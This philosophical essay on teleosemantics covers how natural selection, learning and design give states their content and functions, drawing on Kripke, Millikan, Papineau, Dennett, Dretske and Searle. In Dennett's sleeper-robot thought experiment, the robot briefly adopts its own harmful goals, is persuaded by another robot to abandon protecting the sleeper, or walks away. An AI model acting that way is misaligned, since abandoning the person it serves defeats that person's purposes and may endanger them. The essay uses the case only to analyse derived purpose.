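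The last problem is that a disposition concerns what you would say, whereas Kripke holds that the relation between meaning and future action "is normative, not descriptive". If you mean addition, you *should* say 125. Many readers have taken this to be an unconditional obligation. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* reports that in a 2021 seminar Kripke said he meant only a hypothetical "should". On this reading, you should answer 125 if you intend to keep to what you meant before. A theory of meaning would then have to identify which answer fits what you meant, but not explain why you ought to give it.

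### The hoverfly's rule

In *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, Millikan (1990) tries to answer the sceptic with biology. On her account, meaning to follow a rule is having the purpose of following it, and a wrong answer is a failure to achieve that purpose. You can't state all your purposes to yourself, since each statement would need interpreting, so Millikan proposes that the most basic purposes are biological, like the heart's.

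Male hoverflies dart after passing females, and also after distant birds and pebbles. A male doesn't fly straight at his target but turns so as to intercept it. Because females are all about the same size and fly at about 8 metres per second, he can do this by following a simple rule. If the target's image is θ degrees from the centre of his retina and is moving across it at ω degrees per second, he turns through

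θ − ω/10 ± 180 degrees.

For example, if θ is 60 and ω is 100, this gives 60 − 10 − 180 = −130, so he turns 130 degrees in the opposite direction. He presumably does no arithmetic. He has a mechanism that turns him this way, and selection favoured it because males that turned this way caught females.

Suppose that, by chance, no female's image has ever crossed a male's retina in a certain direction at between 500 and 510 degrees per second. Then every successful chase also fits what Millikan calls the quoverfly rule, which is to turn as above unless the image is moving in that direction at that speed, in which case the male stays put. Millikan denies that hoverflies have the purpose of following this rule, because the exception did nothing to help any male catch a female. Similarly, a red, fur-lined coat keeps you warm because it is fur-lined, not because it is fur-lined and red.

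Millikan next supposes that all normal hoverflies have a blind spot for exactly those speeds. The quoverfly rule now describes what every healthy male is disposed to do. But staying put at those speeds never helped a male to reproduce, so his purpose is still to follow the simpler rule. He fails to follow it whenever an image moves at one of those speeds. A completely blind male has the same purpose, although he is disposed to follow neither rule. If this is right, a fact about hoverflies sets a standard that their dispositions may not meet.

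The answer works only if the exception really is an exception. Someone with strange enough concepts could describe the quoverfly rule as the simple one, and Millikan just assumes that nature is not divided up that way, which seems reasonable. But a defender of dispositions could make the same assumption and say that you mean the simplest function that fits the answers you are disposed to give. This would rule out quus, but it wouldn't help with Smith, because adding without carrying is no more complicated than adding. To explain why 28 is a mistake, we still need something besides Smith's dispositions, and his history is a good place to look.

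Nobody evolved to add, so Millikan relies here on derived functions, like that of a honeybee's new dance. Rats avoid the taste of anything they ate shortly before falling ill, and selection favoured the mechanism responsible. A rat that falls ill after eating soap therefore acquires the purpose of avoiding things that taste like soap. Similarly, Smith could have acquired the purpose of adding when he was at school. His case is harder, though, because one taste and one illness are enough to fix the rat's new purpose, whereas for Smith we would have to show that his lessons gave his learning mechanisms the function of producing sums and not, for instance, whatever his teacher would accept.

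### Hume's gap

David Hume warned against deriving claims about what ought to be from claims about what is. If the content of Joan's belief implies that she ought not to hold it, a theory that explains content by natural selection seems to derive an "ought" from an "is".

The usual reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that functional norms and norms of content both fall on the "is" side of the is-ought distinction. When teleosemanticists call functions normative, they generally mean just that an item can malfunction. From the history of pineal glands and the state of Joe's, we can conclude that his is malfunctioning, but not that anyone ought to do anything about it. To conclude that a doctor ought to treat Joe, we would have to add a premise that already contains an "ought", such as that doctors ought to help their patients, along with the premise that treatment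 would make him better off.

Papineau defends this position in *Normativity and Judgement* (1999), an exchange with the philosopher Julia Tanney. He considers it "a vulgar, and indeed dangerous, error" to infer that something ought to do whatever natural selection designed it for. Human knuckles may have been selected for hitting people, and some male traits for sexual predation, but it doesn't follow that anyone ought to hit people or be predatory. Likewise, he holds that selection designed beliefs to be true, but denies that this gives us any reason to think they ought to be. He disagrees with Millikan on this point, though he shares most of her theory.

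Papineau accepts that there are truths about how people ought to form beliefs. He thinks they come from the moral or personal value that people place on truth, much as advice about tuning a car comes from wanting it to go fast. But even wanting something does not produce an unconditional "ought". Papineau credits John Broome with showing that "you ought to tune your car" does not follow from your wanting speed and needing a tuned car to get it. We can say only that you ought, if you want speed, to tune your car.

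### Whether content comes with obligations

Those who think content is normative can reply that the descriptive account leaves out part of what it is to have a belief. Glüer and Wikforss distinguish two versions of the view that content is normative in *Against Content Normativity* (2009), and reject both. The first version holds that oughts follow from the fact that a state has a certain content, and the second that norms determine what content it has.

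The first version usually begins with correctness. The belief that there is a cat is correct if and only if there is a cat, so it may seem that you ought to believe this if and only if it's true. Glüer and Wikforss reply that "correct" need not imply an "ought". We can use the word just to sort beliefs into true and false, as we might sort stamps into used and unused.

It is also surprisingly hard to say what the obligation would be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009) reviews several attempts to state it.

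| Proposed norm | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| You ought to believe *p* if and only if *p* is true. | There are far too many truths for anyone to believe them all. |
| You ought to believe *p* only if *p* is true. | If *p* is false, it follows only that you have no obligation to believe it. You might still be allowed to. |
| You may believe *p* if and only if *p* is true. | Critics think a mere permission is too weak to explain why we ought to follow evidence. |

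Glüer and Wikforss add that a norm of truth can't guide anyone. Suppose you tell Joan to believe that there is a cat in front of her only if there is one. To follow this advice, she must first decide whether there is one. Once she has decided, she already has a belief about the cat, and the advice gives her no reason to change it.

On the view that norms determine content, a state gets its content because the thinker is following a rule. If following a rule requires an intention to follow it, the view leads to a regress, because that intention also needs content and so depends on another rule. If following a rule does not require such an intention, it is unclear how it differs from merely behaving in a regular way.

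Jarvis (2012), in *Norms of Intentionality*, replies that these arguments concern norms for thinkers, whereas the norms involved in content apply to the states themselves. He compares beliefs to maps. In his example, a man draws a map of Eugene, Oregon, from memory and gets some streets wrong. A city planner draws a plan for redeveloping Eugene, and by coincidence the two drawings are exactly alike. Where they differ from the present city, the map is incorrect but the plan isn't, because a map is supposed to match the city, while the city is supposed to come to match the plan. The map is bad even though the man might have done the right thing in drawing it that way, for instance if he had bet on its accuracy and wanted to let a friend win.

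A map can't follow rules, so nobody has to explain how its norms guide it, and no regress starts. The fact that no one could believe every truth doesn't matter either, because the norm sets a standard for beliefs that exist and doesn't require anybody to form them. This is a good reply to Glüer and Wikforss's arguments about guidance. It also makes Jarvis's view very close to Papineau's. Jarvis says that a machine for torturing children works correctly when it tortures them, and that this isn't good in any way.

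Jarvis nevertheless insists that the "ought" is real. He contrasts it with the "ought" in "If you want to harass the neighbours, you ought to play loud music", which we can paraphrase as "Loud music is an effective way to harass the neighbours". He thinks we can't paraphrase "A chair ought not to collapse" in this way, because when we say it we embrace a standard for the chair.

But we can restate claims about selected functions without "ought". "Joe's gland ought to secrete melatonin" can mean that earlier glands secreted melatonin, that this helps explain why such glands exist, and that Joe's gland is of the same type. So by Jarvis's own test, selection does not give us a real "ought". An engineer could also see that the torture machine was broken while hoping nobody would ever fix it, and it is hard to see what standard the engineer would be embracing.

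Jarvis might accept the point about selection, because he doubts that a history of selection is enough to give a thing a purpose. A falling stock market can frighten people into spending less, which helps keep the market low, but staying low is not the market's purpose. He suggests that a thing has a purpose when it persists because it promotes something good. If so, his norms depend on what is good as well as on what has persisted, and a teleosemanticist who appeals only to selection cannot adopt them.

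### Whether selection sets any standard

The descriptive reading gives up the claim about what people ought to do, but it still needs functions to determine which representations are correct. Cash (2008), in *The Normativity Problem*, argues that selection cannot do this. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A state with a definite content must be correct in some circumstances and incorrect in others.
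2. Teleosemantics derives this difference from the state's function.
3. To describe the function precisely enough for misrepresentation to be possible, teleosemanticists tacitly rely on human practices, especially that of explaining actions by giving beliefs and desires as reasons.
4. Those practices are already normative, so selection has not explained the difference.

Carolyn Price's defence of Millikan over the kimu seems to rely on a view about good reasons for climbing a hill, rather than on selection, to decide between the two contents.

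The argument is less convincing where the theories agree. For example, they agree that the frog's state doesn't mean *fly or lead pellet*, and ruling that out doesn't require a view about reasons. Cash has therefore shown at most that selection doesn't always narrow the possible contents to one.

He himself proposes that correctness exists only within human practices, and that evolution explains how creatures with such practices came about. This avoids deriving norms from selection, but a frog that snaps at a pellet would then be wrong only by our standards, if at all. Someone would also have to explain how a practice sets a standard, given that a whole community can be disposed to make the same mistake. Toribio (2008), in *Normativity*, discusses the work of John Haugeland, who concluded that neither biological nor social rules can account for telling the truth.

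Bauer (2007), in *Normativity without Artifice*, raises a more basic doubt, that "success" and "failure" may only be metaphors when we apply them to evolution. The Moon's gravity helps explain the tides and its magnetic field doesn't, but raising tides is not the Moon's purpose. Likewise, some lineages survive and others die out, but it isn't obvious that the survivors have met any standard. Bauer quotes William James's complaint that we treat survival as "a sort of actual should-be", when without an onlooker it is just one possible outcome. Bauer believes nature contains norms, but looks for them in processes that correct departures from a standard, and doesn't think past correction is enough.

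Teleosemanticists can accept much of this. They need a difference between effects that explain why a type of item exists and effects that don't, and that difference would exist even in a world without observers. They don't need survival to have any value. Saying that Joe's gland is failing then means only that it can't do what explains why pineal glands exist. Anyone who thinks failure must involve more will find this account too thin, but it does distinguish a damaged gland from an organ that never had the function of secreting melatonin.

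### When working properly does harm

We can test whether a function determines what ought to happen by looking at cases where performing it does harm. In an example from Millikan, a rat eats corn and then falls ill from an unrelated infection. Its learning mechanism performs its function, so the rat now has the purpose of avoiding corn. But corn is the only food available, and the rat will starve unless it eats some. Likewise, a hoverfly may follow its turning rule perfectly and chase a bird, which then notices and eats it.

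It would be bizarre to say that the rat ought to avoid the corn. A defender of the prescriptive reading might reply that it ought to, but that the danger of starving outweighs this. Outweighed obligations usually leave a trace, however. If you break a promise to meet a friend because you have to take someone to hospital, you still owe the friend an explanation. Suppose a hospital patient had acquired an aversion like the rat's to the only food available. The doctors would have no reason to preserve it, not even a weak one that the patient's hunger outweighed. Once we know what the aversion will do, its function seems to give no reason to keep it.

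Someone can also hold an incorrect belief without doing anything they ought not to do. In an example of Papineau's, an elderly man believes that his risk of cancer is low, and he avoids evidence about it because he knows that it would upset him. If his belief is incorrect, it presumably fails to do what beliefs were selected to do. But Papineau does not think that the man is clearly doing anything improper, and it is hard to disagree if nobody else is relying on the man's judgement.

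Some philosophers still hope to derive a real obligation from natural purposes. In *Deontic Intentionality*, Gabor (2024) defends the rule that one ought to believe *p* if and only if *p* is true. Gabor argues that people live by cooperating in an endless variety of ways, so there is no limit to the truths they might hope to reach or use. The rule works like an instruction that applies if you are leading a human life. Selected function alone does not provide this rule, which also relies on a special account of what it is for an activity to require something. The elderly man could also grant that human life in general requires true beliefs and still ask why he should want to know about his own chances of cancer.

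The phrase "supposed to", as in "a belief is supposed to be true", has some authority within a role or a game. In draughts, you are supposed to capture your opponent's pieces. Jarvis imagines a girl who does this so thoroughly that her little sister loses interest in learning to play. Although the girl played well, perhaps she should have played worse. The rules define what counts as winning, but they give nobody a reason to win, or to play at all. Selected functions have even less authority, because players at least agree to the rules of a game, whereas nobody agreed to the selection that gave the pineal gland its function. A designer's intentions may have more authority, at least over people who have reason to respect them. Doctors pay attention to functions because patients usually suffer when their organs stop performing them. When a patient would be better off without a function, as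 with contraception, doctors are often willing to stop it.

Of the three claims, selected function directly supports the one about working properly. It also supports the claim that a state can be correct or incorrect, but only with a theory of which part of the history fixes the state's content. Even with such a theory, there may be more than one standard for the frog. Selected function supports no claim about what someone ought to do. Whether Joan ought to have looked more carefully depends on what was at stake, such as whether her hamster was loose in the garden.

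## Purposes from designers and purposes from natural selection

A pineal gland and a corkscrew can both fail to do what they are for. The corkscrew's purpose comes from people who wanted to open bottles, while the gland's comes from natural selection, which involves no intentions. If teleosemantics is right, the standard for whether Joan's beliefs are correct also comes from selection or from learning. Philosophers disagree about whether this makes her purposes her own or borrowed, like the corkscrew's.

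A thing's purpose is derived if another agent or process gave it that purpose, and original if the purpose does not come from another mind's intentions. The corkscrew's purpose is derived but not original, while the gland's is both, because natural selection is a process without intentions.

A purpose is intrinsic, as the term is used here, if a thing has it whether or not anyone interprets the thing as having it. A purpose can be original without being intrinsic. Suppose selection gave the frog's state F a function, but whether that function is to detect flies or small dark things depends on how biologists choose to describe frogs. F's function would be original, since nobody intended it, but F would not be intrinsically for detecting flies.

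### A coin detector in Panama

In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, Dennett (1988) argues that human thoughts have meaning in the same way as the states of a vending machine. His example is the "two-bitser", a device in American drinks machines that accepts quarters (25-cent coins) and rejects other objects. When it accepts a coin, it enters a physical state, Q, which we would naturally take to mean that a US quarter is present.

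A good enough slug, or fake coin, also puts the device into Q. This is a mistake only because the people who design, own and use the device want it to detect quarters. Nothing in the mechanism makes it a mistake, since the slug causes Q by the same laws of physics as a quarter does.

From 1966 to 1984, American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas from the same stock as US quarters. Standard vending machines could not tell the two coins apart, so a two-bitser could work in a Panamanian drinks machine without adjustment.

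| Object accepted | In the United States | In Panama |
|---|---|---|
| US quarter | correct | error |
| Quarter-balboa | error | correct |
| Slug | error | error |

Nothing inside the device has changed, but accepting a quarter is now an error. It is less clear whether the device is correct when it accepts its first quarter-balboa. For Dennett, this depends on how it got to Panama. If the holder of the Pepsi-Cola franchise there chose it for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, it is right the first time, even if its counter still includes the coins it took in America. If it arrived by accident, the first acceptance means nothing, but later ones can be correct once somebody notices that the device is useful and puts it to work.

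Many philosophers would accept all this about a vending machine but not about a person. Suppose someone moves Jones to a planet that has no horses, only schmorses, which look like horses to everyone except trained biologists. Jones sees one and has a thought that he would express by saying "That's a horse". Fodor, Dretske and others hold that there is a fact about whether he wrongly thinks he sees a horse or rightly thinks he sees a schmorse, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett sees no more reason to expect such a fact about Jones than about the two-bitser.

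### The sleeper's robot

Dennett also imagines a machine much more capable than a vending machine, which may seem too simple to compare fairly with a person. In his example, you want to see the 25th century, and the only way is to sleep in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. The capsule will need energy and protection for more than four hundred years, and you cannot rely on your descendants to provide them. A fixed installation couldn't move out of the way if someone decided to build a motorway through it, so you put the capsule inside a giant robot that can move.

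Because you will be asleep, the robot has to find energy, notice dangers and make its own plans. It will compete with other people's robots, though sometimes it will do better by cooperating with them. It will set itself further goals, some of which may take a century and may turn out badly for you. Another robot might persuade it to stop protecting you and join a different project.

Anyone who thinks artefacts can have only derived purposes must say the same about this robot, however well it plans. Dennett then turns the claim on human beings:

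1. The robot's purposes are derived because it exists, and can plan, only because somebody built it to keep the sleeper alive.
2. Organisms are what Richard Dawkins called "survival machines", which natural selection shaped in ways that preserved their genes.
3. Human beings are therefore related to the process that shaped them as the robot is related to its designer.
4. So human purposes are derived too.

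Calling human purposes derived isn't meant to belittle them. *Two Improvements to the Intentional Stance Theory* explains that Dennett thinks all meaning is ascribed, so ascribed meaning is not second-rate. If derived purposes are good enough for people, the robot's purposes are not defective just for being derived.

The third step is the weak one because it compares the sleeper, who had a plan, with genes, which cannot plan or want anything. Dennett raises this difficulty himself, and replies that selection does the designing, without foresight, and genes only benefit from it. He thinks the parallel still holds because selection can favour a design for one reason rather than another, as it favoured hearts for pumping rather than for thumping.

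That reply defends the claim that selection can give things functions, but it does not show that selection, like the sleeper, has purposes of its own to pass on. If selection has none, human purposes are derived from a process but are still original, because they come from no other mind. The robot's purpose of protecting the capsule is not original in this sense, because it comes from the sleeper, so the two cases differ.

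### Whether there is a fact about what selection favoured

Dennett's second conclusion, which doesn't depend on the first, is that when two accounts of a thing's function are equally well supported, there is no fact about which is right. We can ask an engineer what a part is for, but we have no instructions to consult for what natural selection produced. Since Dennett derives meaning from function, he also holds that there is no fact about which of two equally well-supported interpretations of a thought is right. On this view, wherever our purposes came from, they are not intrinsic.

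Millikan (2021), in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, objects that this confuses having poor evidence about history with history being indeterminate. We may never find out why some ancient fish had a certain fin, but selection still favoured the fin for whatever it did.

Part of the disagreement between Dennett and Millikan is over which of two ways of predicting behavior is more basic. You take the design stance when you predict that a smoke alarm will sound because somebody designed it to. You take the intentional stance when you treat something as rational and predict that it will do what makes sense given its beliefs and desires. Dennett thinks the intentional stance is more basic because we use it even to work out what evolution designed, while Millikan thinks the design stance is.

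She argues that treating people as rational relies on a belief about their history, because we see only a tiny sample of anyone's behaviour. If a few ink marks in the corner of a sheet of paper look like some streets in Stockholm, you can't conclude that the rest of the sheet looks like the rest of Stockholm unless you think somebody drew a map. Similarly, a few sensible actions are a good reason to expect more only if something shaped the creature to behave sensibly.

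This is a good reply to the argument from missing instructions, but it doesn't give every function a precise description. Millikan accepts that what selection favoured can be vague or ambiguous. She claims only that the vagueness is local, as it seems to be in the frog's case.

### Whether selection is like a programmer

Even if selection favours things for definite reasons, it may not give them purposes the way a programmer does. Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, raises two objections to Dennett's parallel.

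The first is that selection may explain too little. Elliott Sober, like Cummins, holds that selection only eliminates, so it cannot explain why an individual animal has a trait. Neander replies that selection can help explain this when its effects accumulate over many generations, and Nanay leaves the dispute open. But Dennett needs to explain only why a trait is present in a population, as with the zebra's stripes.

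The second objection is that a thing can help explain something without being the source of its purpose. Nanay avoided spilling coffee on a white shirt one morning, which partly explains why it was still white, but the shirt's colour doesn't derive from that in any interesting sense. A programmer contributes much more, because designing a computer to do a calculation is enough to give it that function, even if a power cut stops it from doing the calculation.

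With hearts, Nanay argues, there is a gap. Selection favoured earlier hearts for pumping. To conclude that yours has the function of pumping, we have to know that it is the same type of thing as they were, and there are difficulties with each way of deciding this:

- If hearts are whatever has the function of pumping blood, the explanation is circular, because it uses the function that it was supposed to explain.
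- If hearts are whatever has a certain structure, malformed hearts don't count, and it is hard to find a structure that fish and crocodiles share.
- If hearts are whatever descends from earlier hearts, the same rule groups an eagle's wing with the foreleg of an ancient amphibian. We could count only recent ancestors, but Nanay argues that how recent they must be depends on when selection began to favour the limb for something else. That brings function back in.

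The worry about damaged organs that Davies raised against historical theories also applies to factory products. If a corkscrew machine jams and produces a straight piece of wire, the wire counts as a bad corkscrew because it came off that production line. If origin can settle what the wire is, it is not clear why it can't also settle what a heart is.

A historical theorist can say that the eagle's wing has the function of flight because it descends from forelimbs that selection has recently favoured for flying. That selection took place however we classify the forelimbs, so the explanation doesn't seem circular. Nanay's objection therefore shows that selection works less directly than a programmer does, but it doesn't show that selection can't give a thing a function.

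### Reasons of one's own

John Searle would reject Dennett's argument because he thinks nothing has a function unless a mind assigns it one. *Screwdriver Philosophy; Searle's analysis of technical functions* quotes him as saying that functions are "never intrinsic but are always observer relative". That includes the functions of hearts as well as screwdrivers. But according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *speech acts and intentionality*, Searle holds that states of the mind or brain have intrinsic meaning, and that words have only the meaning they derive from it. Searle (2014) says in *Theory of Mind and Darwin's Legacy* that consciousness creates observer-relative things but is not itself observer-relative.

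If this is right, functions depend on minds, so teleosemantics cannot use them to explain minds. But it would also mean that if people cared only about thumping, the heart's function would be to thump. Historical theorists can reply that pumping explains why there are hearts and thumping doesn't, whatever anyone cares about. Searle could accept this and still refuse to call pumping a function, but teleosemantics relies on this difference between pumping and thumping more than on the word "function".

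Searle also has to explain error. If Joan's history doesn't determine that her thought is about cats and not *cats or small foxes*, something else must. Dennett thinks those who believe in intrinsic meaning must either rely on introspection or appeal to evolution after all. Introspection wouldn't help Jones, who would report the same thought whether it was about horses or schmorses.

Dretske agrees with Searle about ordinary machines, but thinks learning can make a difference. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, explain his view by asking why a machine is wired as it is. An engineer connected a thermostat's metal strip to the heating because the strip's bending indicates the temperature. The strip's reliability therefore helps explain the wiring, but only through what the engineer knew and wanted, so the reasons for the wiring belong to the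 engineer rather than the thermostat.

A rat is in a box with a lever and a light, and pressing the lever brings food only when the light is on. At first, one of the rat's inner states indicates that the light is on but doesn't make the rat press the lever. After enough rewards, that state comes to cause pressing because it indicates that the light is on. Nobody had to wire this connection into the rat's brain. On Dretske's account, the state now represents the light, and what it represents helps to explain what the rat does. In a letter that Dennett quotes, Dretske says an artefact could acquire original intentionality but could not have it at the moment of creation.

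Dretske sometimes went further, and in 1993 he called genuine artificial intelligence impossible because real intelligence has to be learned and nothing artificial can be learned, as Butlin (2022) notes in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had already discussed artificial networks that learn. *Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993), a reply to Dretske, distinguishes between a machine gaining a new inner state and a state it already had coming to represent something. Designers could therefore install a state that is bound to become a representation once the machine is at work.

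Dennett asks why only learning should give a state its meaning. Soon after hatching, a baby cuckoo tries to roll the other eggs out of the nest, which gets rid of rivals for its foster parents' attention. The cuckoo hasn't learned to do this and presumably has no idea why it does. If trial and error within one life can give a state its meaning, it is hard to see why trial and error over thousands of generations could not.

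Dretske's defenders can say that, without the learning requirement, far too many things would have reasons. The flowers of the scarlet gilia change colour at the height of summer, so something inside the plant must keep track of the season, but it would be odd to say that the plant acts for a reason. Butlin finds this answer unsatisfying as it stands because it doesn't explain what learning contributes.

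Other people's purposes can also shape what an animal learns. A psychologist decided that the rat would get food for pressing the lever when the light was on, so the psychologist's intentions help to explain the rat's habit, as an engineer's explain the thermostat's wiring. The rat differs from the thermostat because it wanted the food anyway. If this desire makes the rat's reasons its own, those reasons depend partly on something that the psychologist did not give it and that it may not have learned at all.

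### How artefacts get their functions

An artefact gets a function most simply when its maker intends it to do something. Intentions can give a thing a function that nothing has ever performed. A box built to detect ghosts has that function, even though it will always fail. Selection could never produce a ghost detector, because it can favour an item only for effects that earlier items had.

*Artefacts and Collective Intentionality* says that designers deliberately give a screwdriver its shape and size, while users also have intentions, such as turning a screw with it. A user may intend something different from what the designer had in mind. In *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*, Ramana, Steve and John discuss a hammer that someone now uses only as a doorstop. Steve suspects there is no deep fact about whether it is still for pounding nails, because everything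 depends on people's intentions. Ramana says it always had the function of a doorstop, since it was always suitable for holding doors open. But being suitable for a use isn't enough to make that use a thing's function. A hammer is also suitable for sinking a sack in water, yet one that is too light to do so isn't malfunctioning.

Copying can give an artefact a function that nobody intended. In 1908, the French philosopher Alain wrote of Breton fishing boats that every boat is a copy of another boat. Bad ones sink before anyone can copy them, so the sea affects which designs get copied. A curve in the hull may be there because it helped earlier boats through rough water, even if no builder ever thought about it. Helping boats through rough water would then be the curve's selected function in the ordinary sense, though people do the copying.

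The sources of purpose often work together. Aspirin began as a painkiller. Doctors later found that small doses help prevent blood clots, and this is now part of the reason manufacturers make low-dose tablets.

A designer's purpose and a purpose from selection can also conflict. Suppose boatbuilders fix a heavy iron figure of a saint to the keel, hoping to please the saint and bring good luck. The figure's weight makes the boats capsize less often, so more of them come home and builders copy them. One function of the figure is to please the saint, because the builders intend it to. Another is to keep the boat upright, because that is why the design spread. If someone replaces the iron with painted wood, the new figure may serve the builders' purpose perfectly but fail to keep the boat upright.

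*An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) argues that nothing within an artefact limits it to what its makers intended, and that a complex artefact can have different ends at different levels. Lockery and Stich describe a thermostat that opens a friend's garage door on warm days, perhaps to let the dog out. If the friend has wired the door badly, the thermostat can work as its manufacturer intended while the whole arrangement fails to let the dog out.

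Dennett takes cases like these to show that there need not be one right answer about what a thing is for. If someone tries to make a pocket watch and produces a useless watch that is a superb paperweight, the maker's word doesn't settle whether it is a watch or a paperweight. That seems correct, but some answers can still be wrong. There are facts about what the maker intended, how people have used the object and why they copied it, and each sets a standard that the object can fail to meet. There may be no further fact about which standard gives *the* function.

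### Wanting sex and having descendants

More than one standard applies to human beings too. Dennett says that our interests as we see them may diverge from those of our genes, even though we exist only because our ancestors passed those genes on. For example, people presumably want sex because ancestors who wanted it left more descendants. But if a couple who don't want a child use a condom and it works, they get what they wanted even though the sex produces no child.

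A careless version of teleosemantics contradicts this. *Modeling intentionality in the human brain* summarises Millikan's theory by saying that what desires are about depends on the advantages they gave our ancestors. Taken literally, this would mean that the desires for sex, food and warmth are all the same desire, for descendants. The same problem arose when it seemed that the frog's state might mean *fitness-enhancing thing*, but here it concerns a state's effects rather than its causes.

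Papineau says that a desire is for the effect selection favoured it for producing. This doesn't settle whether the desire for sex is for sex or for children, because it produced children by producing sex. His treatment of thirst suggests that the desire is for sex. Thirst has done its job once water is in the body. Likewise, the desire for sex has done its job once the couple have had sex, and other parts of the body are responsible for what happens to the sperm.

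A good reason to draw the line there is that desires guide action by combining with beliefs. If the couple learned that they were infertile, a desire for descendants would give them no reason to have sex, but a desire for sex still would. The desire's role in planning therefore fits *sex* much better than *descendants*. So Papineau's formula needs to include how the desire combines with beliefs now, as well as the history of selection.

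The couple's other desire, not to have a child, is harder to explain by selection. Delaying a birth can help the children a couple already have, but some people never want any. Papineau can say that the desire gets its content from its parts, including a concept of a child that people also use when they want children or look after them.

For Millikan, the couple's intention to avoid pregnancy has a derived function, like John's intention to bury his phone. Its function is to prevent pregnancy, even though the capacity for planning that produced it spread because past plans helped people survive and reproduce. If the condom works, the intention performs its function without contributing to reproductive success. Neither the desire nor the intention has to be malfunctioning.

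Genes and natural selection have no wishes, so the couple defy their genes or cheat selection only in a metaphorical sense. If the sleeper's robot abandons the capsule, however, it defeats the plan of a real person, who may die as a result. Selection can determine what would satisfy a desire, or what would count as a failure in Joe's pineal gland, even if the only people who want the desire satisfied or the gland to work are the people who have them.

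Even in the robot's case, the sleeper's wishes would matter as much if someone else had built the robot, so they don't matter merely because the sleeper gave it its purpose. And if the sleeper died in the first year, the robot would still have the purpose of guarding the capsule, but it could walk away without harming anyone.

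## Irrationality: the creature's failure or its designer's

Suppose an engineer builds a household robot that believes whatever he tells it. He tells it the cellar is dry. The robot's sensors show half a metre of water, but it believes him, walks down the stairs and short-circuits. It seems to have reasoned badly, although every part of it did what the engineer designed it to do. If standards of good reasoning come from functions, it is hard to say which standard the robot failed to meet. The same difficulty may arise for people, since natural selection may have favoured thinking too well of oneself.

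### The objection

These examples suggest an argument against explaining rationality by function:

1. Standards of good reasoning come only from selected or designed functions.
2. A creature can work exactly as selection or a designer shaped it to work and still reason badly.
3. In that case, nothing in the creature falls short of its function, so any shortfall lies in the selection or the design.
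4. But bad reasoning is the creature's own failure.
5. So standards of good reasoning do not come only from functions.

The reverse case supports the same conclusion. Suppose a wire comes loose, so that the engineer's statements no longer affect what the robot believes. It now relies on its sensors and stays out of the cellar. Surely it reasons better than before, yet premise 1 seems to imply that it reasons worse, because it has stopped doing what he designed it to do.

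This argument is a reconstruction, and the closest published argument is an objection by Toribio. It starts from John Haugeland's example of a bird species that evolved where most yellow butterflies are poisonous, and avoids them all. Haugeland argued that if a healthy bird rejects a rare harmless one, biology gives us no grounds for saying that the bird mistook it for a poisonous one. Toribio disagrees, and thinks biology can explain how the bird made a mistake without malfunctioning, but can't explain a mistake that the thinker should have avoided. Suppose a trained logician knows that London is larger than Paris, learns that Paris is larger than St Louis, and concludes that St Louis is larger than London. We can ask the logician for reasons and find fault with them, but we can't do this with the bird. *The Phylogeny Fallacy and Teleosemantics* (2024) discusses a related objection, that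 it is an error to explain facts about an individual by the evolution of its kind.

Premise 3 is odd as it stands. The engineer wanted a trusting robot and got one, so his design did what he intended. Natural selection has no intentions, so it can't fall short of them either. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, notes that philosophers have long discussed the purposes of living things by comparing them with artefacts. That comparison misleads here, because an engineer who tried to build a careful reasoner and produced a careless one would have failed, whereas evolution can produce a careless reasoner without anyone having failed.

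The premise also assumes that everything in a properly working creature performs its function. But most healthy sperm never perform theirs, and the same may be true of beliefs.

### False alarms

An alarm that goes off too often is the simplest example of a mechanism that makes errors while working as selection shaped it. Nanay (2023), in *The selective advantage of representing correctly*, imagines two mice. The jumpy one runs whenever anything approaches, even the shadow of a plane. The calm one runs only if the thing smells like a cat and has visible whiskers. The calm mouse makes fewer mistakes but is less likely to survive if many cats have no whiskers, so selection can favour the jumpy mouse.

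The jumpy mouse's alarm still means that a cat is coming. On Papineau's account, as on Millikan's, its content depends on when running helps, and running from a plane's shadow doesn't help a mouse. So the alarm, like the beavers' splash, can be false nearly every time. Such alarms are for getting the mouse away from a cat, and a false one fails to do that even though the detector works perfectly. Premise 3 is therefore wrong about the mouse.

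The mouse is less clearly an example of bad reasoning. A person can leave a building when the smoke alarm sounds while thinking that someone probably burnt the toast. The mouse presumably has no such separate judgment. A single state both registers the cat and makes the mouse run, so the mouse can be cautious about cats only by sometimes registering one that isn't there.

The same reply applies to the robot. Its belief is false, though no part of the robot is faulty. The mechanism that moves its legs uses the state to keep the robot out of water, and can do this only if the cellar really is dry. The belief would be true if the state meant only that the engineer *said* the cellar was dry, as one might think if he designed it to match his statements. After the wire comes loose, a part is faulty but the belief is true. This is less puzzling if we distinguish the state from the mechanism that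 produces it, because damage to a mechanism can make its products more likely to do what they are for.

### Whether selection favours true belief

All this assumes that selection favoured beliefs for being true, at least on the occasions that mattered. W. V. Quine thought it obvious that true beliefs help creatures survive, and wrote that those whose inductions always go wrong have "a pathetic but praiseworthy tendency to die" before they reproduce. Dennett claimed in 1987 that natural selection guarantees that most of an organism's beliefs will be true. Stephen Stich replied that selection favours whatever helps reproduction, and that a cautious way of forming beliefs often helps more than an accurate one, even though it produces more errors. Dennett thought such cases were rare.

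Nanay thinks they are common, because "reliable" can mean two things that tend to conflict. Godfrey-Smith named them after Descartes and William James:

- Cartesian reliability is the probability that *p* is true, given that the creature believes *p*. It is high if the creature has few false beliefs.
- Jamesian reliability is the probability that the creature believes *p*, given that *p* is true. It is high if the creature misses few truths.

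The jumpy mouse has high Jamesian reliability about cats, because it rarely misses one, and low Cartesian reliability, because it often believes a cat is there when none is. An animal does best by noticing all the food it can when food is scarce and everything that looks like food is safe. If food is plentiful but a lot of poison looks like it, the animal does better to avoid false beliefs. Neither kind of reliability is an advantage everywhere, so Nanay concludes that selection does not favour accuracy in general.

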